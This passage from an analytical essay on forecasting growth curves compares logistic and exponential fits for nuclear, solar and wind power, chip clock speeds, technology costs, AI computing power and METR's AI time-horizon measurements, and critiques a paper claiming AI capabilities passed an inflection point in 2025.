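The later record fits the curve fairly well. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Renewable energy highlights* (2026) lists nuclear capacity at 407 GW at the end of 2025, about 10% above the fitted ceiling after four decades. Nuclear power's share of the world's generating capacity is only 3.9%, because other sources have kept growing. pv magazine's *Solar and wind take over global power growth in 2025* (2026) reports no sign of a significant nuclear revival.

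The usual explanations for nuclear power's ceiling are rising construction costs, slower growth in electricity demand, and public opposition, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. A shortage of fuel or sites doesn't explain it, and Hansen and colleagues describe the resource potential of nuclear power as theoretically unlimited. European hydropower followed a similar curve because the remaining sites became too expensive. Engineers could have surveyed dam sites decades in advance, but they had no similar way to measure the limits of nuclear power.

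Hansen and colleagues report that logistic fits to nuclear and hydropower data from before 1985 would have predicted the eventual ceilings to within 20%. Their appendix does not seem to support this for nuclear power. It lists only three nuclear capacities from before 1985, for 1970, 1975 and 1980, and the logistic curve through them levels off at less than half of the capacity the world eventually built.

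### Solar and wind power

Forecasters have used linear, logistic and exponential curves to predict the growth of solar and wind power, and all three were badly wrong for solar.

Earlier scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, consistently underestimated the exponential growth of solar capacity, according to *Beyond 2050*, a paper on the future renewal of solar and wind installations. Trellis, a news site about sustainable business, reports that in 2012 the IEA expected solar power to generate 550 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030. The world passed that figure by 2018, and the International Renewable Energy Agency reports 2,106 TWh for 2024, nearly four times what the IEA had expected for 2030.

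Trellis explains that energy models often assume linear growth in solar and wind power. If growth has been accelerating, assuming equal yearly additions from now on implies that the acceleration has just stopped, which on an S-shaped curve happens only at the inflection point. The assumption is therefore less cautious than it may seem, because it implies a claim about the ceiling. Forecasters who repeat it every year move the implied inflection point forward by a year each time.

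Hansen and colleagues looked for a slowdown in global wind and solar capacity from the late 1990s to 2015. By 2015, the world had 433 GW of wind power and 229 GW of solar. Wind power's relative growth rate had fallen significantly, while solar power's rate showed no overall decline but had dropped markedly after 2010. Logistic curves fitted the data better than exponential curves, which left a systematic pattern of errors, first too low, then too high, then too low again. The logistic fits put the midpoint of growth in 2013 or 2014 for solar power and between 2013 and 2015 for wind power.

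The table compares their ceilings with the capacity IRENA reports for the end of 2025. It also includes two simple alternative forecasts that a forecaster could have calculated from the same data. One assumes the same additions every year as in 2015, and the other extends the 2015 level at the exponential growth rates Hansen and colleagues estimated.

| Forecast from data up to 2015 | Solar | Wind |
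|---|---|---|
| Logistic ceiling | 314–397 GW | 640–832 GW |
| Constant additions, level in 2025 | 739 GW | 1,063 GW |
| Exponential growth, level in 2025 | 4,600–7,600 GW | 2,400–3,200 GW |
| Actual level in 2025 | 2,397 GW | 1,291 GW |

Solar capacity is now six to eight times the ceiling in the logistic forecast. In 2025 alone the world added 514 GW, more than the total capacity Hansen and colleagues expected it ever to have. The exponential forecast missed by less, but it was still about two to three times too high. For wind power, the forecast of constant additions came within 18% of the actual level, and the other two were much further off.

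Hansen and colleagues detected a real slowdown. Solar capacity grew by an average of 46% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 26% a year from 2015 to 2025. For wind power, the rate fell from 22% to 12%. But they wrongly assumed that relative growth would keep falling in a straight line as capacity rose, until it reached zero. Solar power's growth rate fell and then held steady, and capacity still grew by 27% in 2025.

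Their own results gave reason to doubt the ceilings, because the total depended on whether they added solar and wind power together before or after fitting. A single curve fitted to the combined capacity had a ceiling of 1,218 to 1,633 GW, while the separate ceilings added up to only 954 to 1,229 GW. These 95% intervals barely overlap. The world had 3,688 GW of solar and wind capacity at the end of 2025.

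Hansen and colleagues also produced an optimistic version by treating industry forecasts for the years up to 2020 as observations. This raised the total ceiling to about 1,800 GW, still less than half of today's capacity. They took the forecasts as further support for a logistic curve. But industry forecasters can also be too cautious, and their forecasts would then add a slowdown to the data that did not occur.

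Checking what the ceiling meant would have helped more than improving the fit. At the output per gigawatt that IRENA's figures imply, 397 GW of solar panels would generate about 1.4% of the world's electricity. Hansen and colleagues listed several mechanisms that might halt growth, including high costs, the need to replace old equipment, and solar power's tendency to lower electricity prices at sunny hours, but said their data could not show which was at work. The effect on prices, for example, becomes severe when solar panels supply much of the midday demand, so it is hard to see why it would halt solar's growth worldwide at 1.4% of electricity.

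Solar power seemed to have saturated in Europe by 2015. Additions fell from 22 GW in 2011 to about 8 GW in 2015, when capacity stood at 97 GW and the fitted ceiling was between 95 and 104 GW. The data covered almost the whole curve, and in the simulations described earlier, such data gave precise ceilings. But growth then resumed, which shows that even a complete S-shaped curve can be the first of several. IRENA's figures imply that Europe generated about 340 TWh from solar power in 2024, roughly three times what 100 GW of panels produce there in a year.

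### Could anyone have rejected exponential growth?

Rypdal (2018) replied to Hansen and colleagues in *Empirical growth models for the renewable energy sector*, before the outcome was clear. He argued that errors in such data are roughly proportional to the level and persist from year to year, so he fitted the logarithms of solar and wind power consumption. For solar power, the fit kept improving as he raised the logistic curve's ceiling from 550 TWh to a million TWh, which meant that the best logistic curve was an exponential and the data contained no information about a ceiling.

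For wind power, Rypdal found a best-fitting ceiling less than 50% above the level at the time, which he considered unrealistically low. He questioned whether the fall in wind power's growth rate was statistically significant. Deviations from the exponential trend lasted about four years, so two decades of yearly data contained only about five independent readings. When he simulated 100 exponential series with random shocks of the right size, the real series looked like one of them. He concluded that nobody could yet reject exponential growth, but thought this might become possible around 2020 if growth continued to slow.

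He preferred to model growth as a power of time, with an exponent of about 2.7 for solar power and 2.0 for wind. Under this model the percentage growth rate falls steadily, but there is no ceiling. The curves still underestimated solar power, which they projected would overtake wind in 2034. In 2024 solar generated 16% less electricity than wind, but it grew by 28.6% that year, against 8.5% for wind. Another year at those rates would bring the two level. Solar's growth rate in 2024 was also its highest since 2018, whereas a power law implies a steady decline.

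Extending an exponential trend was no more reliable. *How predictable is technological progress?* calculated in 2015 that solar power would supply 20% of the world's primary energy by 2027 if it continued to grow by 42.5% a year. The paper presented this only as an extrapolation. Solar power supplied 6.8% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use, so solar power will not reach 20% of primary energy by 2027.

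### National growth rates as a guide to the world

Growth in countries that adopt a technology early may show how fast the rest of the world can adopt it. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) studied the 60 largest electricity markets and fitted S-shaped curves wherever growth had become steady. The maximum yearly gain in share of total electricity supply averaged 0.8 percentage points for onshore wind and 0.6 for solar.

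*Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, the researchers' summary for the Breakthrough Institute, adds that most countries with steady growth had already passed the inflection point. Ireland reached 2.6% a year for wind and Chile 1.8% for solar, but large countries rarely exceeded 1.5% for wind or 1.1% for solar. Countries that started later did not grow faster, despite cheaper equipment. The researchers suggest that the conditions that delay adoption, such as unfavourable politics, also slow it afterwards.

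These rates have been a good guide to global growth in wind power. IRENA's figures imply that wind generation rose by about 0.6% of the world's electricity supply in 2024. Solar generation rose by 1.5% of supply, well over twice the average national maximum and more than almost any large country had achieved by 2021. One year's gain is noisier than the peak of a fitted curve, but the difference is too large to be mainly noise. The 1.8% reached by Chile, the fastest small country, is still higher, so it was a better upper limit than the average.

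The same research group has since dropped the S-shaped curve. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that national growth starts erratically, accelerates briefly, and stops accelerating when the technology supplies about 3% of a country's electricity. Growth then stays fairly steady for a long period, with bursts and lulls. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so an inflection at 3% would imply a ceiling of 6%, but Europe as a whole got about 16% of its electricity from wind and 9% from solar in 2024, by IRENA's figures.

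In tests on past data, simple measures of these phases forecast better than fitted S-curves or year-on-year trends. Jakhmola and colleagues also found that peak growth in the leading countries is a reliable upper bound on worldwide growth. Both results concern the speed of growth and don't determine its final level.

In the supplement to their projections, Jakhmola and colleagues cut off the records of onshore wind, solar power, gas turbines and mobile phones at successive dates and fitted a logistic curve each time. The estimated ceiling, L, was unstable, which they call the "moving L" problem, so they avoid fitted ceilings. Their model simulates many possible histories of national growth, cuts them off early, and estimates how the early national figures relate to the eventual global outcome. It then gives a range of probabilities for the real world. Their central projections for solar and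 wind power exceed those in scenarios based on current policies.

### Survivorship bias

Researchers mostly study technologies that succeeded, because those leave long records and attract interest. The literature on adoption covers hybrid corn, antibiotics, televisions and mobile phones, but seldom products that reached 1% of their market and disappeared. Averages from such data therefore overstate the chance of success for a technology whose future is still unknown.

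Suppose 100 technologies each reach 1% of their potential market, then 30 go on to reach at least half of it and 70 stall below 5%. If a data set includes all 30 successes but only 7 of the stalled ones, its success rate is 81%, compared with 30% for the original 100. The early curves may look identical in both groups, so fitting them more closely would not correct this overestimate.

Rules for choosing data can create this bias even when researchers do not set out to study successes. Comin and Mestieri describe a comparison of ten technologies, each of which had to have data from at least 95 countries. A technology can rarely meet that condition unless it has spread around the world. The 120 technologies behind the factor-of-two forecasts mentioned earlier were all mature. Those forecasts started when a technology had reached 5% of its eventual level, which a forecaster can identify only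 afterwards.

Including technologies that became obsolete, such as sailing ships and open-hearth steel, does not solve the problem, because they had succeeded before something better replaced them. Jakhmola and colleagues examined a somewhat broader sample of 15 technologies, including geothermal power and the burning of bagasse, the fibre left over from sugar cane. Both have stayed at a few tenths of a percent of the market or less. Marine energy, from tides and waves, is even smaller. According to IRENA, it had 0.5 GW of capacity in 2025, about one five-thousandth of solar capacity.

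Estimates of how long technologies take to spread widely have a related bias. Slow-spreading technologies may still be spreading when researchers collect their data, so including only completed curves makes the average time too short. It can also make early saturation look normal. Hansen and colleagues, for example, supported their solar forecast by comparing it with nuclear power and European hydropower, which had both already stopped growing.

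A fairer sample would select technologies at an early date and follow all of them, regardless of how they turned out. For example, it could cover every energy technology that supplied 0.1% of the world's electricity in a given year. It would include nuclear power as it looked in the 1970s, when it was growing fast with no visible limit, and solar power as it looked in 2015, when its growth seemed to be running out.

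## How long do exponential trends last, and what ends them?

A quantity with no fixed ceiling can grow exponentially for decades, usually because new sources of growth replace those that run out. The trend ends when no replacement arrives in time. Computing power for AI probably cannot keep growing at its present rate much beyond 2030, because money and electricity would run short. AI's capabilities could still improve as fast as they do now if AI does enough of the research, but there is conflicting evidence on whether this is happening.

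### Successive S-shaped curves

Suppose a technology advances in generations, each with its own logistic curve. Each generation has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before and reaches its midpoint five years later, and all have a k of 1 per year. If the sequence never ends, their combined total grows exactly tenfold every five years, an average of 58% a year. The table shows the total for the five years after one generation's midpoint.

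| Year | Growth of that generation | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 52% |
| 2 | 20% | 45% |
| 3 | 8% | 57% |
| 4 | 3% | 72% |
| 5 | 1% | 69% |

A forecaster who watched only the one generation would predict stagnation just before the total's fastest year. Extending the total's trend instead means relying on growth from the next generation, which supplies only a tenth of the total at the start of the table. Without that generation and its successors, the total would have grown by 61% instead of 69% in the year before the table begins, and by 18% instead of 45% in the table's second year.

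Some totals are products instead of sums. A processor's speed, for example, is the number of operations per clock cycle times the number of cycles per second. The total's continuous growth rate is the sum of the factors' continuous growth rates, so when one factor stops growing, the total's growth rate falls by that factor's contribution and the total keeps growing at the lower rate.

A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts' growth rates do, because the fastest-growing part makes up more and more of the total. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's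 share rose. This shift cannot fully explain the acceleration, because at those rates Anthropic would have needed about 70% of the revenue to produce eightfold growth, and it had less than half at the end of 2025.

### Transistors and clock speeds

Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell, a 2024 AI chip that joins two pieces of silicon in one package, has 208 billion. That is 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore predicted this rate in 1975, and people now call it Moore's law.

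Until about 2005, smaller transistors also allowed faster clocks. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and the effect is now called Dennard scaling. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage by the same factor, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and each uses half the power. The chip therefore does much more work without getting hotter.

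Dennard scaling, in which transistors shrink without producing more heat per unit of area, works only while their operating voltage keeps falling. Transistors leak a little current even when switched off, and the leakage grows as engineers lower the voltage needed to switch them on. At room temperature, it rises tenfold for roughly every 60 millivolts of reduction in an ideal transistor, and for about every 70 to 100 millivolts in a real one. The 60-millivolt figure depends on temperature, not size, so making transistors smaller doesn't help. By the early 2000s leakage accounted for a substantial part of a chip's power use, and operating voltages stopped falling at around 1 volt. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors and speeding up clocks as before would have doubled the heat per unit of area with every generation.

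Clock speeds rose from 0.74 megahertz in Intel's 4004 processor to 3.8 gigahertz in its Pentium 4 of 2004, doubling every 2.7 years. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version that autumn. Twenty years later, its fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 gigahertz, less than double the 2004 speed.

A curve fitted to clock speeds up to 2002 would not have shown the coming slowdown, because speeds had recently been rising faster than their long-run average. This is the late damping described earlier, in which growth stays exponential until a limit takes effect. The physics of transistors provided earlier evidence of the limit. Dennard's 1974 paper had already noted that leakage does not scale with the rest of the transistor, and in 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that chips on their existing path would produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor by 2005.

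Even so, the semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap projected clock speeds of 6.7 gigahertz for 2007 and almost 29 gigahertz for 2016. Engineers had found ways around earlier limits, and the roadmap assumed they would do so again.

Computing power kept growing after Dennard scaling ended, because chipmakers used the extra transistors to put many processors on one chip. Programs that can split their work across processors continued to gain much more than programs that must run step by step. Training a neural network splits up well, so AI was among the uses that the end of Dennard scaling hurt least.

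### How forecast errors grow with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested how well exponential trends predict technology costs. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each year in each series, they forecast later costs by extending the average rate of change over the previous six years of data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

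In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant, μ, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, since each year starts from wherever the last one ended. If a forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from the error in μ, which matters more the further the forecaster extends the line. With m = 5, the second term is larger beyond five years. The observed squared errors grew with the horizon as this formula implies, but were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond matched them by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year.

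Transistors had one of the steadiest records relative to their speed of improvement. Over 38 years, their cost fell 39% a year (μ = −0.50), and K was 0.24. The table applies the full error formula to a forecast based on the whole record.

| Years ahead | Central forecast: cost falls by a factor of | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.8 to 53 |
| 10 | 150 | 16 to 1,400 |
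| 20 | 22,000 | 630 to 770,000 |

The ten-year range is wide but still useful, because at 39% a year it means reaching a given cost four and a half years early or late. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The relationship Farmer and Lafond fitted across all 53 technologies implies that a cost that halves every year would have typical yearly shocks of a factor of 1.7.

Farmer and Lafond saw clear breaks in several series but concluded that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting impossible. They did not count how often trends broke. Forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to 16 years, which would be unlikely if growth rates often changed permanently. But progress at long horizons tended to be slower than forecast, and beyond 11 years there was some evidence that this was more than chance.

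The sample has the survivorship bias described earlier, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving. This test excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose.

Adding production data does little to improve exponential forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared time trends with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

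### Computing power for AI

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That is almost twelvefold growth a year, far faster than chips were improving, so most of it had to come from paying to use more chips.

The trend couldn't last because training runs would have become too expensive. Suppose a leading run cost $5 million in late 2017 and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before. To stay on trend, a run would have had to cost about $185 billion by late 2022 and $1.5 trillion a year later.

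Growth slowed but remained fast. Human Progress, a website that collects data on long-run trends, reports that training computation rose 100 million-fold in the 11 years between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. At OpenAI's rate, it would have risen about 500 billion-fold. OpenAI had already counted a 300,000-fold rise by late 2017, so computation grew only about 330-fold over the next six years, doubling every nine months. Across all notable AI systems, the doubling time since 2010 has been about six months, compared with 21 months before that. The twelvefold trend therefore broke soon after OpenAI published it, but extending the pre-2010 trend would have produced a much worse forecast.

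Growth in the supply of chips has slowed as well. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. In the example of successive curves, growth in the total also slows briefly just before the next generation takes over.

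When growth in chip sales slows, growth in the installed stock slows more gradually. If sales had grown sixfold a year for a long time and then suddenly slowed to 2.5-fold growth, the stock would still grow 3.9-fold in the first year and 2.9-fold in the second. Capacity for different uses of the same chips can also grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. It attributed this largely to newer chips and expected the pace to slow.

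The largest single systems have grown as fast as the world's total computing capacity, or faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, through more chips and better ones. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But training runs cannot outgrow the total supply forever. If training computation quadruples each year while the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, the share of that capacity used by a single run has to rise 1.6-fold a year, unless the runs get longer. At that rate, if one run used 2% of the world's chips, a run about eight years later would need all of them.

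Capabilities have not followed the slowdown in chip sales. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* treats reasoning as a second component on top of the underlying language models. Comparing capabilities with chip sales overstates the contrast between inputs and results, because the installed stock of chips was still growing faster than sales. Still, a forecaster who expected slower progress because this one input had slowed would have been wrong.

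### How long can money and electricity last?

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026, reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), total up to $740 billion, 1.8 times the 2025 amount. Not all of this is for AI, but the increase is consistent with the growth in chips. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year, 1.8 times the spending buys 2.5 times the computing power.

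The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts of power at the start of 2026. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per watt grows 1.4-fold, power demand also grows about 1.8-fold a year. The table extends both series at that rate.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | AI power demand at the start of the year |
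|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 10 GW |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 18 GW |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 32 GW |
| 2029 | $4.3 trillion | 58 GW |
| 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 105 GW |
| 2031 | $14 trillion | 189 GW |

The world now invests roughly $30 trillion a year in everything from housing to factories. Four companies would have to spend about a quarter of that in 2030 and nearly half in 2031. Electricity would become a worldwide constraint slightly later. If electricity supply grows by 4% a year, AI would use about 4% of the total at the start of 2031, but it would need most of the supply added that year and more than all of the supply added in 2032. Local shortages of power and grid connections could slow construction well before then.

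These dates do not depend much on where the limits lie. Spending and power demand both double every 14 months in this projection, so a limit twice as high would postpone the slowdown by only 14 months. The dates do not depend much on the starting point either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's power use in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, and starting the projection at 20 gigawatts instead of 10 would bring the power dates forward by 14 months.

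Financing may become difficult earlier. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of the four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) in the third quarter of that year. Sustaining 1.8-fold annual growth in spending would then require outside money or much higher revenue. Todd's figures show that AI companies' revenue has been growing faster than capital spending, so the build-out could continue for some time if that growth lasts.

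Reaching these limits would slow growth without stopping it. If spending rose by only 20% a year and chips kept getting cheaper at their current pace, the computing power sold each year would still be 1.7 times the previous year's. It would double every 16 months instead of every nine.

### Can AI research replace growth in computing power?

Slower growth in computing power would matter less if researchers found better algorithms faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic, described earlier, is the strongest evidence that AI is already helping them do this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with access to internal data and about fifteen staff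 interviews.

The figure depends on which models and methods are used. Other ways of analysing the same scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased internal models make a lasting change in the growth rate look more likely.

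*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

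*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Capabilities depend on both training computation and algorithms, so doubling overall progress through algorithms alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labour must become four to nine times as productive. Ideas also get harder to find over time, so Cotra puts the present figure at roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

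Data on code output are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, calculates that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line is worth as much as before. That may not be true, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

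Cotra's argument also implies that a one-time boost from AI would fade. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 50% a year and computing power for experiments grows 2.5-fold. To keep algorithms improving at twice their old rate, effective research labour would have to grow about 5.6-fold a year. Hiring provides only 1.5-fold growth, so the speed-up from AI would need to almost quadruple every year. If it grew more slowly, progress would gradually slow from its doubled rate. Once AI does nearly all the research, the amount of research labour depends on how many copies can run and how fast, and so partly on computing power.

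In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code but that progress had not sped up significantly. These findings come from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, as summarised in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

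Seven weeks later, the company's own chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may help a lot and still only keep progress on its old trend, as a new generation of technology does in a long exponential trend. So a steady index doesn't show that AI contributes little. The results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also differ because the companies themselves differ, and METR's lower estimate for all developers together fits that explanation. Outsiders can't easily check this because each company measures progress on its own index.

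Developers could also end the trend deliberately. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had reported the 3.4-month doubling time in 2018, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A curve fitted to past progress could not predict whether companies will slow down.

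## Have AI capability trends begun to level off?

AI capabilities had not levelled off by November 2026, at least on tasks whose results a computer can check. The length of software task AI can complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and about every four months from 2024 onwards. A paper from February 2026 argued that growth had already passed its inflection point, but by then METR had measured a model well above the ceiling implied by the paper's curve. However, METR's main test has few tasks left that AI cannot do, so a slowdown that started now could go unnoticed for months.

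### How METR computes a time horizon

METR tests AI systems on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's "human time". The current set has 228 tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR had no usable human times for 29% of them and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

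Each AI system attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that describes how its chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, gets longer:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

METR estimates a and b separately for each system. The 50% time horizon is the task length t at which the probability of success p equals one half, which is 2^(a/b). The curve relating p to t is also logistic, but it runs over task length instead of calendar time, so its ceiling of 100% success does not limit the horizon.

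A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

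METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Horizons at 80% success were about one-fifth as long but followed a similar trend.

METR also noted at the time that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but it had data from only six models. A larger set of tasks that METR released in January 2026 supported the faster rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports tenfold yearly growth from that update, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

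The exponential curve explained 98% of the variance in the logarithms of the original horizons and fitted far better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. But a logistic curve still far below its ceiling would have fitted about equally well.

### An inflection point in June 2025?

The best-known argument that capabilities are levelling off comes from Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, more than five months before the last model in the data. Kwa and colleagues had reported a logistic fit with an inflection point far in the future.

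A logistic curve levels off at twice its level at the inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated from the inflection date, 6 June. Two of the 15 models were released on either side of that date: OpenAI's o3 in April, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4 in July, with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Interpolating between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection point and a ceiling of just under three and a half hours. This is a rough estimate, but the fitted curve typically misses the measured horizons by only about five minutes, so the fit's actual ceiling is unlikely to be far off.

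METR had already measured a model above that ceiling, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models in the fit. METR added it to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, and Cotra gives its time horizon as about five hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date.

| Model | Added to METR's page | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
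|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | probably at least 16 hours | at least 4.7 |

These horizons are imprecise, and METR changed its tasks in January 2026, so the multiples are approximate. But even the lower end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above 3.5 hours. Growth was also speeding up, with the horizon rising about 2.2-fold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 and then about 2.4-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in less time. A logistic curve through those three models therefore has no ceiling.

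### Why the fit found a ceiling

Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimises squared errors in their logarithms. Using the horizons themselves gives almost all the weight to the latest and largest readings, as with the epidemic curves fitted in levels. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 137 minutes, so a 10% error for GPT-5 adds about 1,200 times as much to the sum of squares as a 10% error for GPT-4.

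The fit therefore hardly depends on data from before 2024. A logistic curve that has the June 2025 inflection point and passes close to o3 and GPT-5 starts with a doubling time of about three months. Extended back to March 2023, it puts GPT-4's horizon at about 20 seconds. The measured value is 12 or 13 times as high, but the absolute difference is less than four minutes, smaller than the curve's typical error.

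The few models that determined the fit came out during a slower period. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5 in August, the horizon grew by about half, a doubling time of six and a half months. This was close to the long-run trend but slower than the pace since 2024. On a linear scale, the latest models lay almost on a straight line, as points on a logistic curve do near its inflection point. Fitting the logarithms would have given more weight to the previous six years, and the slower period would have looked like a small departure from a long trend.

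The paper compares the curves by their mean squared error in levels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 minutes for the logistic curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, since each curve minimises a different kind of error and the logistic has an extra parameter. They also had too few models to hold any back for a test. Testing the curves on the next model would have been informative, because the logistic curve has a ceiling of three and a half hours and could not have predicted Opus 4.5's result.

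### Base models and reasoning

A second argument in the paper does not depend on that single curve. Ge and colleagues split capability into the underlying language model and the reasoning that developers train on top of it:

h = γ₁ b (1 + γ₂ r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning. Both b and r depend on the release date, and r is zero for a model that doesn't reason before answering. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Because the two parts multiply, better reasoning can keep the time horizon growing after base models stop improving.

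Ge and colleagues tried three curve shapes for b and r, and logistic curves fit best. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the end of rapid progress in base models went unnoticed because reasoning models had begun to arrive, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Growth would continue only if another advance of similar size followed.

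They support the argument with a theorem about a simpler product of k logistic curves, whose inflection points are evenly spaced at intervals of α:

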